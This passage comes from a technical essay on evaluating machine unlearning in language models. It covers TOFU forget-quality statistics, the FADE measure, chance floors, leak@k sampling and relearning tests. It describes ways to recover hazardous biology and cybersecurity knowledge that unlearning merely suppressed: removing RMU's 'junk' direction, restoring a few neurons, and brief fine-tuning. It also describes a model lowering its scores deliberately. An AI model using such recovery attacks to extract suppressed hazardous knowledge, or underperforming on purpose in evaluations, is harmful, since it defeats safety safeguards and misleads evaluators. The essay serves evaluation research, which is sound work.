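with every probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A low ratio means that the model prefers the truth. Each model gets one ratio per question, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. For any value r, one can count the share of each model's ratios that are no higher than r. The test looks for the value at which these two shares differ most and calls the difference D. As *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) shows, the p-value is then approximately

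2 × exp(−nD²).

The p-value is roughly the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call it "forget quality" and treat a high value as strong forgetting. They use the conventional cut-off of 0.05, and *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) states that a value above 0.05 indicates successful unlearning.

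The same gap can pass or fail depending on the number of questions, n, because n is in the exponent of the p-value formula. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of 0.40 with 40 questions, 0.0007 with 200, and less than one in a million with 400.

This effect appears in the same paper, where Maini and colleagues compared their reference models with the original Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on any of the invented authors. The p-value was 0.0031 on the 400-question forget set, 0.0297 on the 200-question set and 0.1650 on the 40-question set. Inverting the formula gives gaps of about 0.13, 0.15 and 0.25. The model passed only on the smallest set, even though the gap was largest there. It failed on the other two despite having no training on the invented authors, presumably because it hadn't learned the style of the answers either.

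The rule did little harm in the original experiments. None of the four unlearning methods reached 0.05 on the 40 questions, and the models that got a high forget quality on the larger forget sets had become unusable. Maini and colleagues also warn that a model producing gibberish could get a high forget quality, because it may find right and wrong answers equally unlikely, and they therefore report general usefulness alongside it. (A model with random weights did not benefit from this in their own checks, where its p-values were all below 0.001.)

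Later papers have relied more heavily on the p-value. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 40-question set and describes it as close to the upper bound of 1. But a p-value doesn't measure how similar two models are, and 0.99 on 40 questions is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also treats the two sets of ratios as independent, though both models answered the same questions, which tends to raise the p-value and make passing even easier.

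Researchers don't agree on the cut-off either. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, require more than 0.1 and describe this as TOFU's criterion. FLAT, one of the methods they compare, scored between 0.069 and 0.084 on three models, so it would pass on all three with a cut-off of 0.05 but fails on all three with 0.1. Their own method passes with either cut-off. A lower cut-off makes it easier to claim success here, whereas in an ordinary significance test it requires stronger evidence.

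Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. An upper-limit rule for TOFU would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the upper confidence limit of the measured gap to be below it. The 40-question set would then be the hardest to pass.

### The FADE paper's objection

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) object to forget quality in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* because the score depends on how the correct answer is worded. They report its base-10 logarithm, so 0 is the best possible value. In their test, unlearning 1% of the authors improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word. When they used the original answers instead of the reworded ones, the score fell to −31.05.

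This shows that an improvement in forget quality is a poor measure of progress. It doesn't show that a model full of forbidden knowledge can pass the test, because a logarithm of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, far below either cut-off. The −31.05 is odd, because a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 40 questions can't give a logarithm below about −23, even if the two sets of ratios don't overlap. The calculation must have used more than 40 values per model, so one can't safely compare these figures with other results on the smallest forget set.

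Cho and colleagues propose a different measure, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE). It draws 100 answers to each question from each model and compares how likely the two models consider them:

FADE = E_r[log(r(x)/u(x))] + E_u[log(u(x)/r(x))],

where r(x) and u(x) are the probabilities that the retrained and the unlearned model give to answer x. E_r is an average over the retrained model's answers, and E_u is an average over the unlearned model's. The result is zero if the two models behave identically. More questions make FADE more precise but don't push it up or down, which is a clear advantage over a p-value.

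Retrained models also differ from each other. Cho and colleagues measured this difference using three random seeds, which determine the random choices in training, and used it as a baseline. None of the five methods they tried on TOFU came close to the baseline, and two moved farther from it as unlearning continued. Image generators also remained far from the baseline. Two methods that were 98% to 100% successful at removing a painter's style, according to a classifier, had FADE values between 176 and 342, compared with 84 to 108 before unlearning and less than 2 between retrained models. *TILDE* (2026) later used FADE to evaluate other methods for image models.

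A high FADE value shows that a model doesn't behave like a retrained one, but it doesn't show that the model still has the knowledge. When asked about the profession of an invented author's father, the retrained models guessed plausible jobs such as videographer or dermatologist. One unlearned model only repeated the word "narratives", and another sometimes replied that the subject was beyond its understanding. Both would be far from the retrained models whether or not the facts were still in their weights. Requiring a model to match the baseline between seeds to pass would also leave no tolerance, so FADE still needs a threshold.

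### Errors that the formula leaves out

The standard error assumes that every question is a separate piece of evidence. In MMBench, however, each question appears nearly four times on average. If a model answers every copy of a question the same way, treating the rows as independent makes the standard error almost 50% too small. Questions don't have to be duplicates for this to matter, since several questions drawn from one research paper may stand or fall together. If questions come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth only

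n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Suppose, for illustration, that WMDP-Bio consisted of groups of five with a correlation of 0.3. Its 1,273 questions would then be worth about 580, and Zephyr-7B's upper limit would rise from 33.3% to 34.4%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* deals with related trials by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random from the data and measuring how much the result varies. Evaluators of unlearning could do the same with the questions from each source paper.

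The floor is uncertain too if it comes from testing a comparison model. For example, a floor of 39.9% on 1,273 questions and a tolerance of 5% give a threshold of 42.9%. An unlearned model that scores 40.0% passes because its upper limit is 42.3%. But if the two scores are treated as independent, its accuracy could be up to 3.3 points above the comparison model's, which is more than the 3.0 points the tolerance allows. An evaluator should therefore calculate the upper limit for the difference between the models. Comparing their answers question by question often lowers that limit.

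Prompts add variation of their own. Rotating the options raised the forced-choice accuracy of Chen and colleagues' 8B model by about 12 points on average, although its weights were the same. This difference is larger than many of the margins under discussion. The language of the question matters as well. Lizzo and Heck made a Llama 3 model forget in English, and it passed TOFU's test in English, Spanish and Italian but failed in Hindi script. The evaluator should fix the wording in advance or average over several versions. The averages still come from the same questions, so rotating the options of 120 questions doesn't turn them into 480 independent ones. (What changes of this kind reveal about hidden knowledge is a separate matter.)

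Unlearning also involves randomness, so another run with a different seed can produce a noticeably different model. A confidence interval for one model's score is enough to decide whether to release that model, but not to show that the method works reliably. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports its TOFU result from a single run, so it can't show how much forget quality would vary between seeds. Habbati and colleagues used three seeds for each forgotten class and averaged the results before testing, so each class counted once. In one class, two methods differed by 5.7 points with the main seed, but the pattern didn't carry over to the other seeds.

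### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Developers usually save many versions of a model during unlearning, called checkpoints, and try several settings. If they test all of them and report the lowest score, they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose that 20 models all have a true accuracy of 30% and their scores on 1,273 questions are independent. The lowest score will average about 27.6%. If all 20 had a true accuracy exactly at the threshold, at least one would pass the upper-limit rule 64% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the effect is usually smaller.

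Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, studied the reverse of this problem. Researchers often try many prompts, report the highest accuracy and compare it with the average guesser's score. Yauney and Mimno argue that the best of t prompts should have to beat the best of t guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k questions right, the probability that all t of them do is F(k)^t, which gives the expected best score. On 100 questions with two options, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%, compared with 50% for a single guesser. The study covered six language models on 16 tasks, with up to 200 prompts each. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 cases, but in 56 of these it didn't beat the stronger baseline.

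The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who tries many prompts on an unlearned model and keeps the highest score. With 20 independent tries on WMDP-Bio, the highest score from random guessing would be about 27.3%.

For a developer who reports the lowest score, the calculation has to be turned round. If a model exactly at the threshold has a probability q of scoring as low as the reported result, the lowest of t such models does so with probability

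1 − (1 − q)^t.

This probability should be below 5%. For a score of 31.2% and a threshold of 35%, q is about 0.2%, and with 20 models the probability is about 4%. Zephyr-7B would therefore still narrowly pass at 35% if its score had been the lowest of 20.

The correction requires an honest count of everything the developer tried, including earlier experiments on the same questions. It is safer to choose the checkpoint with one set of questions and test it once on another, which makes Yauney and Mimno's correction unnecessary because the final questions played no part in the choice. WMDP-Bio is just large enough to divide this way, with 398 questions for choosing and 875 for the final test, provided that related questions stay in the same set. New questions that nobody has used to develop an unlearning method would be better, because researchers have been tuning their methods on WMDP since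 2024.

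## How a model can score at chance and still hold the answers

To earn a point on a multiple-choice question, a model has to get through several steps:

1. It reads the question, and the relevant fact influences its activations.
2. It compares the fact with the four options.
3. It connects the best match to the letter in front of it.
4. Its last layers give this letter a higher probability than the other three.
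5. If the test asks for a written answer, it writes the letter in a form that the testing program can read.

If unlearning removes the fact from the weights, the model can't complete the first step. But unlearning can also disrupt any of the five steps while leaving the fact in the weights, and this can lower the score just as much.

### Failures between the fact and the letter

RMU scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces early in the network. Other methods seem to let the model compute the answer and then suppress it in the last layers.

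A model can refuse to answer without losing any knowledge. Chen and colleagues added an instruction to an unchanged model's prompt that made it refuse every question, so it scored zero. A model that refuses only some questions can score at chance. If it would normally get 62.5% right but refuses 60% of the questions at random, it scores 25%.

A strong bias toward one letter also hides knowledge. If a model gives the correct option 2 points and adds 5 points to whichever option is labelled A, it always chooses A and scores about 25%, even though it can identify every correct answer. Rotating the options through the four positions doesn't help if the evaluator only averages the accuracy, because the model still chooses A every time and is right once in four. The evaluator has to add up the points each option received across the four positions, which gives the correct option 13 and each of the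 others 5.

The last step can fail for trivial reasons. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) attributes the low accuracy of some unlearned models on WMDP-Bio to the format of their answers. The paper scores each model in two ways, by comparing its raw scores for the four letters and by reading its next token. In the second method, any token that is not exactly A, B, C or D receives a quarter of a point, the expected value of a guess.

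Giving unreadable answers chance-level credit is fair for a model that has none of the tested knowledge, but any model that never produces a readable answer will also score exactly at chance. On a four-option test, a model that answers readably on 20% of the questions and gets 65% of those right would score 33% under this rule, or 13% if unreadable answers counted as wrong. The evaluator can't tell from either total that the model got 65% of its readable answers right, so unreadable answers have to be reported separately.

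A model can also score low deliberately, by working out the right answer and choosing another.

### How right and avoided answers cancel out

A model that knows every answer, gives a quarter of them and avoids the rest scores exactly 25%. More generally, let s be the share of answers the model knows and g the share of those that it actually gives. If it avoids the correct option on the other questions it knows, and guesses on those it doesn't, its accuracy with k options is

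a = s·g + (1 − s)/k.

When g equals 1/k, the result is 1/k for any value of s, so a model that holds all the answers gets the same score as one that holds none.

A model that still holds every answer on WMDP-Bio could score 25% by answering about 318 questions correctly and avoiding the correct option on the other 955. Unlearning could produce a similar result if training lowered the probability of the correct answer more on some questions than on others, and the developer stopped when average accuracy reached 25%.

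To detect answers hidden by a chance-level average, the evaluator has to sort the questions by something that doesn't depend on the unlearned model's answers, such as the topic or the original model's confidence. Sorting them by whether the unlearned model got them right won't help, because any model scores 100% on the questions it got right and 0% on the rest. Suppose the unlearned model gets 61% on the quarter of the questions where the original was most confident, and 13% on the others. Its average is still 25%, but blind guessing wouldn't produce that pattern.

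Counting how often the model puts the correct option at each rank, as Chen and colleagues did, also helps. On the questions it gets wrong, a model that is guessing would rank the correct option last about a third of the time, while a model that had learned to avoid the correct option might rank it last almost every time.

### What a single choice leaves out

The letter score records only the model's first choice, not the probabilities of the four options. A small change in those probabilities can therefore lower the score by a whole point. If a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.40 and the runner-up 0.30, unlearning only has to lower 0.40 to 0.29. The model then gets the question wrong, even though the correct option is still almost as probable as the one it chose.

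A model's ranking of the options below its first choice can also contain a lot of information. On a four-option test, a model that ranks the correct answer first on a quarter of the questions and second on the rest scores 25%. But anyone who tries its top two options will always find the answer, whereas two blind guesses would find it only half the time.

The probabilities also show how certain the model is. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is

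H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. It is 2 bits when all four options are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. A model with 25% accuracy and an entropy near 2 bits behaves as though it had no preference. If the entropy is near 0.24 bits, it is choosing confidently, perhaps because it always picks the same letter or because training has taught it wrong answers. High entropy doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, though, since noise in the activations can also even out the probabilities.

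### Clearing the "junk" from RMU

In an informal 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Andy Arditi compared the activations of the original Zephyr-7B with those of the version that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU. On prompts about hazardous biology or cybersecurity, the activations differed dramatically from layer 8 onwards. At layer 8, where RMU had trained the model to imitate a large random vector, the RMU model's activations were much larger. Arditi calls the added vector "junk" and thinks it drowns out the model's normal processing.

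To test this, he ran both models on a set of hazardous prompts, averaged their activations at the last token and subtracted one average from the other. This gave him an estimate of the direction in which the junk points. He then removed that direction from the RMU model's activations as it ran. If h is the list of activations and r is the junk direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected activations are

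h′ = h − (h·r)r.

The term (h·r)r is the component of h along r, so the correction changes only that component. He did this for two directions at once, one for biology and one for cybersecurity.

The repair made the model coherent again but restored only part of its knowledge. When asked how a feature of ARM computer chips affects exploit development, the RMU model had produced a string of disconnected words, while the repaired model described the feature sensibly. But when asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral, the original model had named one, and the repaired model gave a fluent answer that none was known.

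On the whole benchmark, the repair recovered about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had removed in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Applying those fractions to the scores Li and colleagues reported would raise WMDP-Bio from 31.2% to about 54%, compared with 63.7% before RMU, and WMDP-Cyber from 28.2% to about 35%, compared with 44.0%. With a chance score of 25%, the share of biology answers the model seems to know would rise from 8% to 39%.

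A single direction can't contain hundreds of facts about viruses, so the recovered answers must have come from the RMU model's own weights, where the ordinary test did not detect them. This means RMU suppressed at least this part of the knowledge rather than removing it.

The knowledge that didn't return may be gone, or the repair may have been too crude to recover it. Arditi suspects a deeper effect, in which neurons that used to help with hazardous questions now produce junk, because RMU changes what they pass on to later layers but not what makes them respond. His preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive.

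In the discussion below the note, a member of the RMU team wrote that their paper had focused on attackers who reach a model through a company's interface and can't edit its activations. He also wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning, and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better name. A method that only scrambles the activations could still be useful for a model behind an interface, but anyone with some technical skill can apply Arditi's repair to a model whose weights are public.

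Repairs like this need a control, because changing a model's activations can improve its score for reasons unrelated to the unlearned knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues raised their filtered models' multiple-choice scores in this way, but the answers did not improve when scored separately. To check for this, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* compares removing a chosen direction with a matched control and several random ones, on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearned on biology with different methods.

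### Shone and Dunlap's study of 23 unlearned models

Arditi examined one method on one model. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, published a much broader test of unlearning methods, using public models unlearned on WMDP-Cyber. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, concludes that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

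*Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (Infobae, 2026) describes a test of 23 models on all 1,987 questions. Under the ordinary scoring rule, the models seemed to have forgotten, because their accuracy had dropped towards chance while their general performance had held up.

Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the wording of the four answers. A common way to do this is to give each answer the score

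(1/L) Σ log p(wᵢ),

where L is the number of tokens in the answer and p(wᵢ) is the probability of its i-th token, given the question and the tokens before it. Dividing by L stops long answers from losing merely because they are long. The model no longer has to connect an answer to a letter, so any damage to that step stops mattering. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still came first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

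The number 14 needs some care, because a model can answer "most" of the questions the original model got right without keeping any of its knowledge. Zephyr-7B scored 44.0% on WMDP-Cyber before unlearning. If it knew 25.3% of the answers and guessed the rest, about 42% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A language model's guesses can come from stable habits, such as a preference for certain wording. A model that lost all its knowledge but kept those habits would still get that 42% right, plus a quarter of the others by chance, for a total of 57% of the questions the original got right, which is more than half.

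A gap between the two scoring rules doesn't by itself show that unlearning hid anything, since GPT-NeoX-20B had such a gap on MMLU without any unlearning. The fairest comparison would be with a model that never learned the material, scored on the same selected questions. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored at chance on a full biology test under this kind of scoring, which suggests that habits of wording don't usually raise scores much.

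The evidence from inside the models is stronger. A neuron in a language model responds to certain text with a number, called its activation. It multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the signal passed to later layers. If unlearning makes the activation 50 times larger, the neuron's contribution to that signal also becomes 50 times larger.

The methods with the best results on the ordinary test work much like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text but still respond weakly to other text. The extra signal disrupts how the model calculates its answer but doesn't delete the underlying knowledge. Arditi found something similar for RMU.

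Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR appear to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. These methods damage the model's handling of ordinary text as well as cybersecurity text. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), adds that neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and several hundred times more active with TAR.

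Shone and Dunlap could recover lost answers in some of the models by returning a small group of neurons to their state before unlearning. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. 凤凰网 reports that the group contained a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons.

Restoring a few dozen neurons from the original model probably uncovers knowledge the unlearned model still holds, rather than putting that knowledge back. According to 凤凰网, deleting a single fact in the companion study on how models store facts usually meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons. A few dozen neurons could therefore hardly hold the answers to a large set of questions, but they could easily produce the noise that hides those answers.

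A second experiment avoids the objection. For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap removed one direction from the activations, much as Arditi had. (K-FADE is unrelated to Cho and colleagues' FADE measure, and CUT is presumably the early version of RMU.) The share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

If these percentages refer to the same questions as the count of 14, the K-FADE and CUT models were not among the 14, because the correct answer came first on fewer than half the questions. They still held most of the answers. A model can therefore also pass a test that scores the wording of the answers while keeping its knowledge, and the count of 14 is probably too low.

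### Why the best scores may come from hiding

Evidence from WMDP-Cyber makes the backdoor explanation more plausible. *SHRED* estimates that the texts used for unlearning contain the answers to only 10% to 15% of the benchmark's questions. To bring accuracy close to 25%, a method therefore has to affect knowledge that isn't in those texts, and making the model react to anything that looks like cybersecurity is a simple way to do so.

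Shone and Dunlap similarly think, according to Infobae, that a technique that really deleted the dangerous information might not do well on today's tests. They also doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the list of material to delete, and suggest separating such knowledge during the original training instead. If they are right, ranking methods by WMDP-Cyber score favours those that hide knowledge broadly over those that remove a little of it properly.

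Infobae points out that the study covers public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones, and that it did not test whether any of the 23 models could help somebody carry out an attack. A model that recognises the right answer among four may be unable to use it. Shone and Dunlap write that the methods "appear" to hide knowledge, which is reasonable because the evidence from restored neurons comes from only some of the models.

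### Asking the same question many times

Like the letter score, tests that use written answers often measure only a model's first choice. Researchers often generate these answers with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. A fact missing from the greedy answer may appear in the tenth or fiftieth random sample.

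Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this by sampling many answers to each question and scoring how much each one reveals. If S₁ to Sₖ are the scores of k answers, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)],

the expected score of the most revealing one. (The k here is the number of answers, not the number of options.) If the score is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, and c of n sampled answers leak, the estimate is

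1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 leaks in 200 answers, leak@1 is 1%, leak@10 is about 10% and leak@64 is 54%. An evaluator who looked at only one answer would almost certainly call this model clean.

Leaks can start with a single unlikely token. In one of the paper's examples, the sensitive answer begins with the digit "1", which greedy decoding never picks. When sampling does produce the "1", the model continues with "3" and "years" with high confidence, because unlearning had made the first token unlikely without affecting the tokens after it.

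Reisizadeh and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on TOFU, on WMDP and on MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles. Leak@k rose sharply with k in almost all settings. One of the news questions asks which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. With greedy decoding, the three unlearned models in the example gave irrelevant answers, including a disclaimer about external websites and the opening of a prayer. When 64 answers were sampled from each model, at least one contained the correct number, 669.

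But the retrained model also produced 669 in one of its 64 answers, though it had never trained on the forget set. It may have learned the number elsewhere or guessed it, since a new number close to the old one is an obvious guess. Either way, one correct answer out of 64 doesn't prove that unlearning failed, so repeated sampling needs a no-knowledge floor as much as the letter score does.

With multiple-choice questions, this floor is very high. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) samples several answers to each WMDP-Cyber question and counts the question as leaked if any of them picks the correct option. A model that guesses afresh every time would leak a share of

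1 − (3/4)^m

after m answers. That is 76% after five answers, 94% after ten and 99% after 16. A leak rate of 90% could therefore be alarming after two answers and meaningless after ten. Written answers are more informative here, because a guesser rarely produces a specific fact without seeing it among the options.

Sampling doesn't affect the usual WMDP score, because the testing program only compares the model's scores for the answer letters and the model writes nothing. For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also had another language model grade written answers from 1 to 3 for how much knowledge they revealed. This can detect knowledge that a letter doesn't reveal, but the result depends on the grading model's judgement.

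Changing the questions can matter as much as repeating them. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that forgetting had succeeded, but altered questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

### Training a model to score at chance

If the test rewards equal probabilities for all the options, a developer can train for them directly. The 2025 method DF-MCQ does this for knowledge about particular people. It automatically generates multiple-choice questions about a person and trains the model until no option stands out. The training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With equal probabilities as the target, one form of it is

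(1/k) Σ log(1/(k·pᵢ)),

where k is again the number of options. It is zero when every pᵢ is 1/k and grows as the model prefers some options to others.

DF-MCQ is designed to avoid what its paper calls obfuscation, which means training a model on wrong or irrelevant information about the person it is supposed to forget. The DF-MCQ paper argues that obfuscation adds knowledge instead of removing any. After DF-MCQ, the model refused more than 90% of the time, and its uncertainty on probing questions was about that of a random choice, much higher than after obfuscation.

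DF-MCQ fixes some faults of an ordinary 25% score. It evens out the options' probabilities on each question separately, so the score can't come from a model answering some questions correctly and avoiding the correct answer on others. It also leaves no confident wrong answers and no informative order among the options, at least on questions like those used in training.

A measure can lose its value once someone trains a model to satisfy it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A lower WMDP score after RMU is evidence of unlearning partly because RMU never trains on multiple-choice questions. A model trained to give equal probabilities may have learned to do so only when it sees four options and a certain name. The facts could remain in its weights, and a question in another form could still elicit them.

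The high refusal rate suggests that DF-MCQ changes more than the model's choice of answer letter. This isn't conclusive, because a model can refuse with all its knowledge intact, as Chen and colleagues' comparison models did. The multiple-choice result would be more convincing if the model also did no better than guessing in formats not used in training, such as the probabilities it assigns to complete answers or its written answers to questions about other facts from the same person's life.

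The same problem affects Robust Unlearning under Leak@k (RULE), a method proposed by Reisizadeh and colleagues. During unlearning, RULE repeatedly samples answers from the model and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. On TOFU, it reduced leak@k almost to zero, even with 128 answers per question. This makes the model more resistant to someone who keeps asking the same question. But because RULE trains on the kind of leak that leak@k measures, the low result is weaker evidence about whether the knowledge would come out some other way.

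### The case for keeping the letter score

The letter score takes little compute to measure. The model reads each question once and writes nothing, and no second model has to grade the result. Sampling 200 answers to every question in WMDP-Bio means generating and grading 254,600 answers. Anyone with the model's weights can repeat the letter test and get the same result, and two laboratories that use the same prompt can compare their scores directly.

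The accuracy test is also good at exposing failed unlearning. Noise, refusals, unreadable answers and a bias toward one answer letter all tend to lower the score of a model that has the knowledge, and they don't help it pick correct answers. If a model still scores clearly above a well-chosen floor after unlearning, the evaluator can reject it without further tests.

Reisizadeh and colleagues provide some support for using simple tests to compare methods. In almost all of their experiments, greedy decoding ranked the methods in the same order as repeated sampling, although it made all of them look safer than they were. A simple test might therefore be enough to choose which models to examine more closely. Shone and Dunlap's results make this less reassuring, because a ranking can stay the same across ways of asking and still put the methods that hide knowledge best at the top.

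The alternatives to multiple choice also have faults. Scoring the probability a model assigns to each answer's text doesn't work for every WMDP-Bio question, and even O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model did much worse on this test than on the multiple-choice one. Written answers need a judge to grade them. An evaluator who runs several tests and takes the worst result also has to raise the score expected from chance, because each extra test is another opportunity for a lucky high score.

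Using two or three scoring rules together is still worthwhile, since one may detect knowledge that another misses. If the results differ, the evaluator should accept the one that shows knowledge, provided that its scoring rule has a proper floor. Even if every score is at chance, the model may still have knowledge that none of the rules detects. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that researchers can't yet certify that any unlearning in a deployed model has removed knowledge rather than just concealed it. It calls for tests by attackers who know which method the developer used. Arditi's repair worked because he knew that RMU adds a fixed vector, which he couldn't have learned from any number of test questions.

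## Testing whether the knowledge can be brought back

Arditi undid part of RMU by removing a direction that he knew the method had added. A relearning test doesn't require knowing how the method changed the model. The evaluator briefly trains the unlearned model on some of the facts it should have lost, then asks it about others. If the model answers correctly, and nobody could infer those answers from the training facts, they must still have been in the weights.

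### How a relearning test works

Deeb and Roger designed the clearest version of the test. It has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knew before unlearning and that are of no help in guessing one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Divide them at random into two parts, T for training and V for testing.
4. Train the unlearned model on T.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

The experiments included the facts that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980, and neither date can be worked out from the other. If a model gets the king's date wrong after unlearning but right after training on the dates of Pac-Man and other unrelated events, that training can't have taught it the king's date. Unlearning may have suppressed both facts in a similar way, so that training on one made the other usable again.

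This reasoning fails if the two parts overlap. WMDP, for example, has two nearly identical questions about what "grunts" are in a hacking tool called Covenant. A model trained on one would get the other right even if unlearning had removed the fact completely.

Older tests measured how many training steps a model needed before its accuracy returned, but nobody knew how many steps would indicate hidden knowledge and how many would indicate fresh learning. The independence of T and V also solves this problem. If the facts are independent, the evaluator can train the model on hundreds of them without teaching it the rest.

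An unlearning method is only as good as its result against the strongest attack, which Deeb and Roger write as

max_A E[acc_V(A_T(U(θ)))].

U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, A_T is an attack that may use the facts in T, and acc_V is accuracy on V. E is the average over different ways of dividing the facts. Training on T is only one possible attack, so an attacker might recover more than the test does.

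### Deeb and Roger's results

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with the model Llama 3 8B and used four sets of facts.

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | events of the 20th century and their dates | pretraining |
| MMLU | groups of subjects with little in common | pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | biology and cybersecurity questions | pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | invented people and their years of birth | extra fine-tuning |

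WMDP-Deduped contains the 785 questions that remained after near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, such as predicting a program's output, were removed from WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Each experiment used 628 of the remaining questions as T and 157 as V.

They tried three unlearning methods. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, minimises

−L_forget + α · L_retain,

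where each L measures how badly the model predicts the texts in that set, and α sets how much weight the retained texts get. The third trains the model on sentences that state wrong answers. In the main results, the strength of unlearning was limited so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5% of its original value, for instance from 60% to 57%. The model unlearned from plain sentences but relearned and took the test in multiple-choice form.

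RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy considerably, while training on wrong answers lowered it less. After training on T, accuracy on V returned almost to its original level on all three datasets of pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on V divided by the original model's, after both have trained on T. It was at least 88% for every method. They also recovered most of the accuracy that Li and colleagues' published Zephyr-7B model had lost to RMU.

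The recovery rate makes the failure look slightly worse than it was, because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all the knowledge and was only guessing would still have a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 52.8%, which is 79% of the way from chance to the original score. That is still a very poor result for a method meant to remove the facts.

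The need to limit damage to other knowledge doesn't explain why these methods failed. Deeb and Roger could still recover the dates after applying RMU to the Years facts so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

They also checked that training on T doesn't teach V. They took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, trained it on T in the same way and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but picking the best result from many settings tends to pick a lucky one. Their usual search covers six learning rates and six passes through the data, and the best of 36 random guessers on 157 questions would score about 32% on average.

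Deeb and Roger also tried the test on knowledge that was certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned the birthdays were untouched. Training on T raised accuracy to 83%. So the test can detect suppressed facts, even when the suppression affects only certain people's birthdays.

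In the ordinary experiment on the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, so accuracy was at most 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. An early version of the paper reported that these facts could be recovered too. The result changed after a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and correct names that appeared twice with different birthdays. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, though this is only one dataset. If they are right, benchmarks of invented facts such as TOFU make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

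### Knowledge that returned without being taught

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, obtained similar results with harmless text. They made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then trained it on questions and answers that never mentioned one chosen book by each author. They did the same with Harry Potter, training on text that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The models produced the missing titles and name more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning.

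Their evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. They trained unlearned models on general information from public articles and had GPT-4 grade written answers to WMDP questions. In one example, the grade was 8 before unlearning, 1 after unlearning and 8 after relearning. But the grade reflects how relevant an answer is to the question, so a fluent, relevant answer could score well even if it was wrong.

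The informal August 2026 study that removed chosen and random directions from six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct also trained those versions on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. The RMU version scored 28.1% before the mathematics training and 69.5% after it, while its MMLU accuracy fell by three points. The NPO version rose from 26.8% to 49.3%, and the smallest gain among the six was five points.

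Some of these gains are not recovered biology knowledge. The gradient-difference version's MMLU accuracy rose from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the training had probably repaired damage to the model's general abilities. The NPO version produced incoherent text whatever the question. When removing a direction changed the two RMU-based versions' choice to the correct option, only 40% to 47% of the texts they wrote gave reasoning that supported the answer, based on a manual reading.

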